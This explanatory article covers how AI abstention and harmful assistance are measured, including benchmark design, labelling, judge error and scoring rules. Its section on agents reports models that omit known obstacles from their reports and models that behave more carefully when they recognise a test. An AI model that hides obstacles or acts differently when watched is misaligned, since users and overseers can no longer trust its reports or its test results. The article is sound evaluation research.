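# Measuring abstention and harmful assistance in AI systems

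## What it means for an AI to abstain, and for its help to do harm

In AI evaluation, abstention is a response in which a model does not commit to an answer or an action, for example by saying that it does not know. Harmful assistance is help from an AI system that makes the result of a task worse than it would have been without the help. The two are related because a model that abstains leaves the task to someone else, and whether abstaining was a good idea depends on how well that person does the task alone.

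The models concerned are mostly large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM learns from a very large body of text to produce plausible text, and its wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an LLM, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Part of the reason is that developers typically build AI advisers to respond every time, as Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*.

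### Abstentions, refusals and failed replies

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as an abstention when it refrains from directly answering the question. This includes admitting a lack of knowledge, expressing uncertainty, or pointing to the part of the question that has no answer. In the paper's example, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The question leaves out the dog's weight, so more medical knowledge would not help the model work out the dose. The reliable response is to ask for the weight, which counts as an abstention just as "I don't know" does.

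The opposite fault is over-abstention, where a model withholds an answer it could have given correctly. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never give a wrong answer, but it would be useless.

*Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), describes the standard method for getting a model to abstain at the right moments, which is to estimate how confident the model is in a response and withhold the response if the estimate falls below a threshold. This method depends on calibration, the match between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but still gets four in ten questions wrong. Calibration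 also does not determine where the threshold should be.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a booking system, a file store or a program that runs code, to carry out a task over a series of steps. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat existed, and only then told the user, who was left with neither booking. Apologising at that point is not abstaining, because the agent has already taken the irreversible step. The paper counts an agent as abstaining only if it leaves the critical action undone and explicitly refuses or asks for clarification. Stopping silently partway through the task does not count, which seems right because a user cannot tell a deliberate stop from a crash.

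A safety refusal looks much like an abstention, and "I can't help with that" would fit both. But in a safety refusal, the model could answer and declines because the request breaks a rule about safety, privacy or law. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built matched requests that show the difference. One might ask how to find the phone number of an invented person, which no model can supply. The matching request asks the same about a real person whose number is sensitive, which a model might be able to supply but should not.

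Researchers define abstention differently. Wen and colleagues count any refusal to answer, including refusals on grounds of harm. That suits a survey of everything a chatbot ought to decline, but it complicates measurement, because a model that only began refusing more chemistry questions as harmful would appear to have become better at recognising the limits of its knowledge. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore treat policy refusals separately. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of how training examples shape a model's behaviour, goes further and uses separate sets of tests for uncertainty and policy refusals, on the ground that mixing them would confound the results.

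A reply can also be broken because the connection drops, the output is empty, or the grading program cannot find an answer in it. *JMed48k* (2026), a test built from Japanese medical licensing exams, scores both broken replies and refusals as incorrect, because a licensing exam measures correct answers. When the testers removed the images from questions that depended on them, models of the GPT-5 family sometimes returned a well-formed reply with an empty answer field and an explanation that the figure was missing. This was the proper response, but it was scored as incorrect, just as a crash would be. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), whose multiple-choice questions include versions with no correct option, computes its abstention rates only from completed replies that the grading program can read. It tracks the rest separately as faults in the testing setup or in the model's ability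 to follow a format.

### Help that leaves a task worse done

Assistance is harmful, in the sense used here, when it makes a person perform worse. An honest tutor that talked a pupil out of a correct answer would do harm. In AI safety, "harm" often refers instead to help for wrongdoers, such as instructions for a weapon or a fraud. Helping a swindler write better letters would not count as harmful here, because the letters improved.

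*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines a system as causing harm when a person who succeeded at a task alone would have failed with the system. It studies systems that narrow a long list of possible answers to a short one and require the person to choose from it. The short list usually helps, but if it omits the true answer, a person who knew that answer can no longer give it. Under this definition, when an answer is simply right or wrong, only people who would have succeeded without help can be harmed. Nobody can identify harm from the assisted result alone, because a person who answers wrongly with the system might also have answered wrongly without it.

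An AI's help can raise average accuracy while making some decisions worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then with the chance to revise after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 decisions, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The rise in accuracy reflects only the net gain of 87 decisions, so a reader who sees only the averages can't tell that 23 decisions got worse.

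Chanda and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of 67.0% to 74.5% for the physicians alone and 80.0% to 85.2% with the AI. A confidence interval indicates how much a result could vary by chance from one sample to another. The method used to compute a 95% interval would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study, and more data make the interval narrower. The two intervals here do not overlap, so chance differences in which physicians took part are a poor explanation for the gain.

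The intervals do not rule out every other explanation, because each physician looked at each question twice, and a second look can change an answer by itself. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people by chance to work with or without the AI. The two groups are then alike on average, so a difference in results that is too large for chance must come from the AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five such experiments with 3,132 participants, who answered hard questions about visual details in films and could always decline. In the first, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult an AI declined 6%. In a later experiment, with no money at stake, people without AI got 28% of the questions right. Those with access to it got 10% right but reported more than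 twice as much confidence.

The experimenters chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so the figures don't measure how often AI advice does harm in ordinary use. They do show that an AI that does not abstain can do harm by stopping people from abstaining too.

### What silence is worth

Suppose a person working alone gets one kind of question right 70% of the time, but follows the AI whenever it answers. If the AI is right on these questions 60% of the time, its answers lower the person's accuracy by ten points, while abstaining leaves it unchanged. On a second kind of question, the person is again right 70% of the time alone, but the AI is right 90% of the time. If the AI abstains here, the person's accuracy stays at 70%, twenty points lower than if it had answered.

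The AI could say "I don't know" in both cases. The value of abstaining varies because it equals the value of the result the person would have reached without help. A test that records only the AI's answers cannot measure this.

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, applied the principle in an experiment. Participants estimated how likely a criminal defendant was to violate the terms of pretrial release. An algorithm made its own estimate, and a second program controlled whether participants saw it. If they didn't, their first estimate became final. Noti and Chen also analyzed data from an earlier experiment in which people always saw the algorithm's estimate after making their own. In 36% of cases the person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's, and in about a third of those cases the person then changed it for the worse.

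Pal, Ji and Srihari (2026), in *DICE*, write the same idea as a subtraction. For a mathematics tutor whose student is in situation x, the value of an action a is

IV(x, a) = μ(x, a) − μ(x, a₀),

where μ is the student's expected progress and a₀ means leaving the student to carry on. Staying out of the way scores zero by construction, and a hint can score above zero or below it. When Pal and colleagues applied this to the interventions prescribed in a set of tutoring dialogues, nearly half had a value of zero or less. The students were simulated and another language model judged their progress, so the share for real pupils could be quite different.

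The 70% example makes the strong assumption that the person always follows the AI's advice. If the person instead followed half of the right advice and half of the wrong advice, both effects would halve, to a loss of five points on the first kind of question and a gain of ten on the second. People follow advice more readily when they start out unsure. In the trials without feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI advice reversed people's beliefs 89% of the time when their initial confidence was low and 44% of the time when it was high. People who can tell good advice from bad will do better than the simple arithmetic predicts, and could gain even from the weaker AI, but people cannot always tell. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several methods of showing an AI fact-checker's output to human raters. Some of these methods helped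 the raters most when the AI was right, hurt them most when it was wrong, and produced no overall gain.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

Most of what the public hears about AI performance comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare different models. One example is *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 sets of questions, some with answers and some without. The usual benchmark score is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, so an abstention counts as a failure. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a school exam that gives no marks for blanks, where guessing can raise a student's mark but never lower it.

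*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong on more than three quarters. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. Deducting points for wrong answers would put GPT-5-mini ahead, but the score would still not account for how the responses affect the person asking.

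| Response | What accuracy records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 point | Whether the person would have been right anyway |
| Wrong answer | 0 points | Whether it replaced a right answer of the person's own |
| Justified abstention | 0 points | The error that the model avoided |
| Needless abstention | 0 points | The right answer that the model could have given |

The omissions can reverse a comparison between two versions of an AI. On a benchmark with equal numbers of the two kinds of question above, an AI that answers everything gets 75%, and so does a person who follows it. The person would get 70% alone, so the AI helps on average, though it lowers their score on the first kind by ten points. If the AI abstains on the first kind, its accuracy drops to 45%, because it gets no credit for half the questions, but the person's rises to 80%. A developer who chose by the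 AI's accuracy would pick the version that answers everything, even though the person does better with the other.

This makes even the line between justified and needless abstention less clear. On the first kind of question, six in ten of the withheld answers would have been right, so most of the abstentions would seem needless if judged one at a time. Yet the person does better when the AI abstains on all of them.

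## Deciding what counts as an abstention and whether it was right

To score abstentions, an evaluator has to decide which responses count as abstentions, and then whether the model was right to abstain. Two reasonable labelling rules can give quite different abstention rates for the same responses.

### Labelling the response

The rules below follow from defining an abstention as a response that does not commit to an answer. Evaluators should settle them before reading any responses, or they will be tempted to adjust the rules to suit the results.

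| Response | Label | What happens under the other label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain "I don't know" | Abstention | Admitting ignorance scores the same as a wrong answer |
| Hedge with an answer attached | Answer, right or wrong | A model can escape every error by adding a disclaimer |
| Clarifying question, no answer | Abstention | The best reply to an incomplete question counts as a failure |
| Correction of a false premise | Abstention, if the premise really is false | Models that handle trick questions well appear never to abstain on them |
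| Partial answer | A separate label for each part | Errors in the answered part disappear, or the withheld part counts as wrong |
| Safety refusal | Its own category | Stricter safety rules look like better knowledge of one's limits |
| Empty or unreadable reply | Fault, reported separately | A bad connection looks like caution |

Hedged answers are the hardest to classify. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it replies, "Probably Canberra, but please check." Under the rule above, this is a correct answer. In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues instead instruct an LLM judge to count a direct reply as an answer only if it lacks sufficient caveats. If the answer to a question changes over time, an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the model's training date counts as an abstention. This rule suits a test of whether models admit uncertainty at all, but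 the judge has to decide which caveats are sufficient, and the resulting rates aren't comparable with those from a test that counts only withheld answers.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of how open models respond to stated scoring rules, checked whether labelling explained a disagreement between two of its measures. It labelled each of 1,000 replies twice, once with its main grader and once with a rule based on the reply's first sentence. The two methods could easily give different labels to a reply that opens with "I'm not certain" and then names a city.

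Corrections of false premises are hard to classify because they contain a claim. In an example from the judge's instructions, a user asks whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. The reply "Leopards don't have wings" counts as an abstention because the model has declined the question as asked. But a model can also wrongly "correct" a true premise, so the evaluator has to check the correction as well as the label.

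Ambiguous questions raise a similar problem. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives the example of asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out, when more than one film has that title. If a model gives the date of each, the AbstentionBench judge would still record an abstention, because the model acknowledged the ambiguity. It seems better to score this reply as an answer, since it gives the user the date they wanted, whichever film they meant. The judge also has no category for partial abstention. It can reply only yes or no, although the people who labelled a sample of replies for AbstentionBench could choose between full abstention, partial abstention and none.

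Itai and colleagues give another reason to label safety refusals separately. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, they found patterns of internal activity that correspond to abstaining on ambiguous questions, on unfamiliar subjects and on harmful requests. Strengthening or weakening one of these patterns also changed how often the model abstained for the other reasons. Training that targets safety refusals could therefore plausibly change how often a model abstains on ordinary questions, and an evaluator who combined the labels would not be able to tell.

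For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the abstention label should be based on the final reply, because that is what the user acts on. When Kirichenko and colleagues also showed the judge the reasoning, the judge detected more expressions of uncertainty, but many of the final answers were still confident.

### Questions nobody can answer and questions this model cannot answer

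Nobody can work out the dose for the dog in the earlier example without knowing its weight, so every model should abstain. A hard competition problem does have an answer, but a weak model might have almost no chance of finding it and should abstain, while a stronger model should try to solve it.

AbstentionBench mostly tests whether models abstain on questions that can't be answered as asked. Each question has a fixed label for whether abstention is appropriate, and the label is the same for weak and strong models, so the benchmark is unsuitable for judging whether a model knows the limits of its own ability. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to recognize those limits, using a reward that ranks success above a safe fallback and a fallback above an error. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious model gave wrong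 answers to 8.9% of problems, compared with 79.1% after standard training, and solved only 3.1 percentage points fewer. These figures imply that it abstained on at least 73% of the problems. Every AIME problem has an answer, so a benchmark with fixed labels would count all of those abstentions as mistakes, though nearly all of them replaced errors.

To find out what a particular model can answer, an evaluator can ask each question many times. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to abstain, describes sampling 256 responses to a question and treating it as beyond the model if none is correct. This wouldn't work for multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing blindly among four options would almost certainly be right at least once in 256 attempts. The share of correct answers among attempts where the model doesn't abstain is more informative.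 If two of eight such attempts are correct, the model has about a 25% chance of answering correctly, and whether it should abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

Questions about invented subjects are a poor substitute for this procedure. Itai and colleagues test the limits of a model's knowledge with questions such as who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*, which does not exist. A model that abstains has detected something useful, but nobody could name the author, so the abstention reveals little about gaps in that model's own knowledge. A question about an obscure real novel would test those gaps better.

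### What AbstentionBench found

To build AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues searched the literature, drew up a shortlist of 82 datasets and kept those in which abstention was right for at least some questions. They also made three new ones by taking mathematics and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. The resulting 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions. The unanswerable ones fall into six groups:

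- **Answer unknown:** nobody has an agreed answer, as with unsolved problems and future events.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue.
- **Stale:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- **Subjective:** the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- **Underspecified context:** the background lacks a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight.
- **Underspecified intent:** the question itself is unclear, for example because it asks about a law without naming the country.

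The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Of the 20 models, Qwen 2.5 32B did best, with an average recall of 71%. Size made almost no difference among the Llama 3.1 models, with the 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions scoring 66%, 64% and 68%. Recall varied much more by type of question, from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to close to zero on medical questions that lacked the patient's details.

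The best-known result is about reasoning models, which get extra training to work through a problem before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of these with the ordinary models they were built from.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, its reasoning version | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, its reasoning version | 80% | 43% |

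Kirichenko and colleagues report that abstention fell by 24% on average. This means percentage points, since the table shows falls of 20 and 28 points. Relative to the ordinary models, recall fell by 30% and 39%. The reasoning models' working often contained expressions of doubt, but they still gave definite answers, sometimes after making up the missing information. Giving s1.1 more room to reason improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which got worse on one set of mathematics problems.

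Two pairs of models are limited evidence for a claim about reasoning models in general. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 66%, close to the 69% of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Still, comparing the models within each pair isolates the effect of the extra training, which comparing o1 with GPT-4o cannot do.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. They told the models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, and to question users whose requests were unclear or rested on wrong assumptions. Recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in needless abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the models' poor reasoning about uncertainty. But if instructions help, then at least some of the original failures happened because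 the models behaved as though they had to answer, not because they couldn't spot the problem.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In May 2026, Pan and colleagues published results for three newer models, using one set of questions from each group. The table shows these newer models' recall.

| Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowable answers | 100% | 96% | 83% |
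| Questions about stereotypes, context missing | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| Answers that have changed | 73% | 36% | 20% |
| Mathematics with missing information | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| False premises | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| Controversial subjects | 86% | 93% | 100% |

False premises and incomplete mathematics problems were still difficult. The low scores on changed answers are harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's score to overconfidence, but Kirichenko and colleagues built that set from questions whose answers changed between late October and mid-December 2024. Later training data may include the new answers, in which case a model trained on it is right to answer. If Pan and colleagues kept the original dates, the low scores may mostly reflect an outdated answer key.

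### Precision, recall and over-abstention

Recall alone would reward a model that abstained on everything, so evaluators also need to know how the model handled the answerable questions. A confusion table shows the results for both kinds of question. Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions and should decline half of them.

| | Model abstains | Model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should abstain | 330 | 170 | 500 |
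| Should answer | 50 | 450 | 500 |

Four measures come from this table:

- **Recall** is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains: 330/500 = 66%.
- **Precision** is the share of abstentions that were right: 330/380 = 87%.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 75%.
- **The over-abstention rate**, as Itai and colleagues define it, is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains: 50/500 = 10%.

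A model can get a fairly high F1 without answering any questions. If it abstained on all 1,000, it would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%, only eight points below that of the model in the table.

Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of questions. Suppose the same model gets 50 questions it should decline and 950 it should answer, which is probably closer to ordinary use. With the same recall and over-abstention rate, it abstains correctly 33 times and needlessly 95 times, so its precision drops to 26% and its F1 to 37%. Recall and the over-abstention rate are safer for comparing results across tests.

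These measures are also easy to misread. Gemini 3 had perfect precision and recall on the controversial subjects but an accuracy of only 50% on those with a reference answer. The lost accuracy must come from wrong answers, because perfect precision means that the model never abstained on a question it should have answered. Pan and colleagues instead blame severe over-abstention. There were probably very few questions, since the recall scores on this set differ in steps of about seven points, as they would with 14 questions.

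The over-abstention rate also has a weakness, because an answerable question may still be too hard for the model. Some of the 50 needless abstentions in the table would have been wrong answers if the model had responded. Strictly defined, over-abstention includes only abstentions on questions the model would have answered correctly. To count these, the evaluator has to run the same questions again without the option of abstaining.

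*What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) tested small models on multiple-choice questions that all had answers, with and without the added option "Cannot be determined". On 1,140 school science questions, a model with 135 million parameters chose the added option 36.5% of the time, but its accuracy fell by only eight points, so most of its abstentions had replaced wrong answers. A larger model trained on pairs of better and worse responses chose the option 86.5% of the time, and its accuracy fell by 49 points, which is severe over-abstention by either definition. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between the models mean little, but the differences here are large.

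### How far a judge's errors move the result

All of these numbers depend on labels, which at this scale come from another model. Kirichenko and colleagues checked their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, against 300 replies that people had labelled. They refined the judge on half of the replies and tested it on the other half, where they report that it agreed with people 88% of the time. With about 150 test replies, chance alone makes that figure uncertain by about five points either way. Pan and colleagues, who use the same judge, give the figure as 82.3% and credit it to Kirichenko and colleagues.

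We can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the measured abstention rate is too high or too low. At 82.3% agreement, the judge gets 17.7% of labels wrong. For a model that really abstains half the time, the measured rate would be 32% if every error were a missed abstention, and 68% if every error were an answer mislabelled as an abstention. If the two kinds of error were equally common, they would cancel out and the measured rate would be correct.

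The evaluator needs to know how often the judge makes each kind of error. If the true abstention rate is *a*, the judge recognises a share *s* of abstentions, and it mislabels a share *e* of answers, then the measured rate is

m = a × s + (1 − a) × e.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested three judges, each with an accuracy of 88% or 89%. Each judge's published precision and recall are enough to calculate *e* and what that judge would report.

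| Judge | Abstentions missed | Answers mislabelled | Reported rate if truth is 66% | Reported rate if truth is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | about 9% | 58% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | about 3% | 51% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | about 2% | 52% | 10% |

So replacing one judge with another of the same accuracy can change a model's abstention rate by six or seven points. The Llama 3.1 8B judge would be particularly misleading about over-abstention, because it would give a rate of about 9% to a model that never over-abstained.

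Judge error also makes models look more alike. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, a true gap of 20 points between two models appears as about 15. By the same ratio, the true fall after reasoning training would be about 32 points, not the reported 24. This assumes the judge errs equally often on ordinary and reasoning models, which may not hold if one kind hedges more.

An evaluator can undo the distortion by rearranging the formula:

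a = (m − e) / (s − e).

Validating an automated judge requires people to label a sample of replies from each model under test, because the judge's accuracy may vary with a model's style. Evaluators should also hide from the judge the expected label, which records whether abstention was appropriate. AbstentionBench gives its judge this label, with a warning that it may be unreliable. A judge that relied on the label would tend to resolve borderline replies in the model's favour, raising both measured recall and precision.

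Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision was close to 100% for most models on most datasets, and concluded that models rarely over-abstain. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests from the UK government, includes a rerun of their benchmark that tested Llama 3.1 8B on 2,104 questions. Recall was 66%, the same as in the original, but precision was only 54%, so nearly half of the model's abstentions were on questions it should have answered. The rerun used the paper's sampling settings and the same judge model, and the gap in precision has no obvious explanation. Until someone finds one, the claim that models rarely over-abstain looks doubtful.

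### Agents that do not mention what stopped them

A single label for the whole task is often too coarse for agents. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can ask the user a question while continuing with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions about minor matters but waits on consequential decisions. The evaluator should label each decision separately, counting waiting as an abstention and going ahead on an assumption as an answer, even if the agent asked first.

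Researchers also disagree about what an agent must do to get credit for stopping. Arora and colleagues let the fallback depend on the task. It could be restoring a database to its earlier state or passing the work to another model. In their maze experiment, an agent had to reach a designated safe square, and running out of time counted as an error. *AgentAbstain* is stricter and gives no credit for stopping silently, so an agent that restored the database without saying so would get credit only under Arora and colleagues' rule.

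The most troublesome case is an agent that runs into an obstacle, hands over what it has and doesn't mention the obstacle in its report. It has neither finished nor abstained, and the user has good reason to think the work is complete. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) includes a test for this called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI found that the new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, although they performed similarly on most other alignment tests.

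The rate could be higher in ordinary use than in the tests, because a model that recognises a test may report more carefully during it. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign of decline.

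To measure omissions, the evaluator can plant an obstacle, for example by removing a file the task requires, and check whether the final report mentions it. The right denominator is the number of tasks on which the agent runs into obstacles. If an agent attempts 100 tasks, runs into obstacles on 20 and fails to report five of them, the omission rate is 25%. Dividing by all 100 tasks would give 5%, and adding easier tasks would lower that figure further.

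## Scoring right, wrong and withheld answers

Once every response has a label, the evaluator has to turn the labels into a score. Developers choose between models partly by their scores, so a scoring rule that favours guessing will tend to produce models that guess.

### Why guessing wins under plain accuracy

Under plain accuracy, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, as in the school exam described earlier. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

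In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that if a test gives each response either 1 or 0 and every abstention 0, abstaining is never a model's best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. They also reviewed ten benchmarks prominent on leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. In WildBench, an LLM grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. The LLM is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply containing factual errors or hallucinations, so a model could still gain by making something up.

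### Charging for errors

The usual remedy is negative marking, which some school exams have long used. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention earns 0, then the average return from answering is

p − L(1 − p).

Answering pays when this is above zero. Rearranging gives p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if p is above

t = L / (1 + L).

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. An evaluator who wants a threshold t can set the penalty to L = t / (1 − t).

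The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1957) studied machines that read characters, and assigned separate weights to correct readings, errors and rejections, in which the machine declined to name the character. In 1970 Chow published a general account of the trade-off between rejecting characters and misreading them. The best rule is to reject a character when the probability of its most likely reading falls below a fixed threshold, and t is the same threshold applied to a chatbot. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow's work with the cost-based model of abstention.

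Chow's rule assumes that the machine's probability estimates are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule stops being optimal when the estimates contain errors. The same is true of LLMs. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will answer when L is 3 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. A low score can therefore come from poor calibration as well as from a lack of knowledge.

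An evaluator can give credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors. A right answer then earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns these into 1, 0 and −L, so the two versions rank models identically. A penalty of 3 is equivalent to giving 75% credit for an abstention. But a model that always abstains scores 0 under the penalty and 75% under the credit, so a published score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator says which version produced it.

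### Three models and one hundred questions

Suppose three models take a test of 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Model C always abstains.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 50 | 0 | A |
| 1/3 | 25% | 46.7 | 46.7 | 0 | A and B tie |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 40 | 0 | B |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 20 | 0 | B |
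| 9 | 90% | −300 | −40 | 0 | C |

A and B tie at L = 1/3 because A has 10 more right answers than B and 30 more wrong ones. Those extra answers improve the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than a third of the credit for a right one. A scores below C once L exceeds 1.5, and B scores below C once L exceeds 5.

OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the 2025 models compared earlier, resemble A and B. Kalai and colleagues published SimpleQA figures for both OpenAI models in September 2025 and reran the test for the 2026 paper.

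| Model and run | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 2025 figures | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-mini, 2025 figures | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini, 2026 rerun | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, 2026 rerun | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

A penalty of a tenth of a point is enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead in both runs. At L = 1, however, it would have scored better by abstaining on every question, because fewer than half of the answers it gave were right. Its abstention rate differs by 11 percentage points between the runs, which suggests that the rate depends partly on how the evaluator sets up the test.

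### Choosing the penalty

The penalty should reflect what an error costs in use. To find it, the evaluator compares both kinds of answer with an abstention:

L = (loss from a wrong answer) / (gain from a right answer).

Suppose a company's chatbot saves £5 of staff time each time it answers a customer correctly, and a wrong answer costs £15 more than passing the question to staff. Then L is 3, and the chatbot should answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

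If the person asking would otherwise try the question alone, an unassisted baseline gives the value of an abstention. The person in the earlier example is right 70% of the time alone and follows the AI whenever it answers. If only the right result matters, a right answer from the AI is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention 0.7. This is the credit version of the score with t = 70%, which corresponds to an L of about 2.3. The AI should answer only when it is more likely to be right than the person is. For someone who gets 20% right alone, L falls to 0.25, and the same AI should answer far more often.

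A single L may not suit a whole benchmark. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less damage than inventing the load limit of a lift. They also note that OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any positive penalty fits that ranking. It seems sensible to report results at several penalties and to state where the leader changes, as in the table for A, B and C.

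High penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key, so a key that is good enough for measuring accuracy may have far too many errors for a test with large penalties. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. If every such error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model that answered everything would have an accuracy of about 94%, but its score at L = 9 would be 35 out of 100.

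### Coverage, selective accuracy and the risk-coverage curve

Models can get the same score in different ways. At L = 1, a model with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones scores 20, and so does a model with 20 right answers and 80 abstentions. Two further measures distinguish them. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. The first model has 100% coverage and 60% selective accuracy, as does Model A. The second has 20% coverage and 100% selective accuracy, and Model B has 60% coverage and 83% selective accuracy.

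With coverage *k* and selective accuracy *s*, a reader can work out the average score per question for any penalty:

score = k × [s − L(1 − s)].

Readers can't work out coverage and selective accuracy from the score alone, because many combinations of the two give the same score. Ravikumar proposes that benchmarks report right, wrong and abstained responses separately, which would let readers calculate both.

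A risk-coverage curve describes a model at every level of caution, not just the single level that coverage and selective accuracy describe. Ravikumar traces this framework to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010 and by Geifman and El-Yaniv in 2017. To draw the curve, the evaluator makes the model answer every question and records its confidence in each answer. The evaluator then sorts the answers from most to least confident and calculates the error rate, called the risk, among the top 20%, the top 40% and so on.

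Suppose model A's 100 answers, sorted in this way, give the following results.

| Coverage | Right | Wrong | Risk | Accuracy of the last 20 answers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 40% | 36 | 4 | 10% | 85% |
| 60% | 50 | 10 | 17% | 70% |
| 80% | 56 | 24 | 30% | 30% |
| 100% | 60 | 40 | 40% | 20% |

The row for 60% coverage matches model B, so B could be the same model as A with a stricter cut-off. A table of single scores would not show this. The last column shows where to set the cut-off. At L = 1 the threshold is 50%, so the model should give the first 60 answers and withhold the rest. At L = 3 it should give only the first 40, which would score 24 compared with B's 20. At L = 9 it should give only the first 20, which would score 10. A and B withhold the same answers whatever the value of L, and at L = 9 both score lower than a model that withholds every answer.

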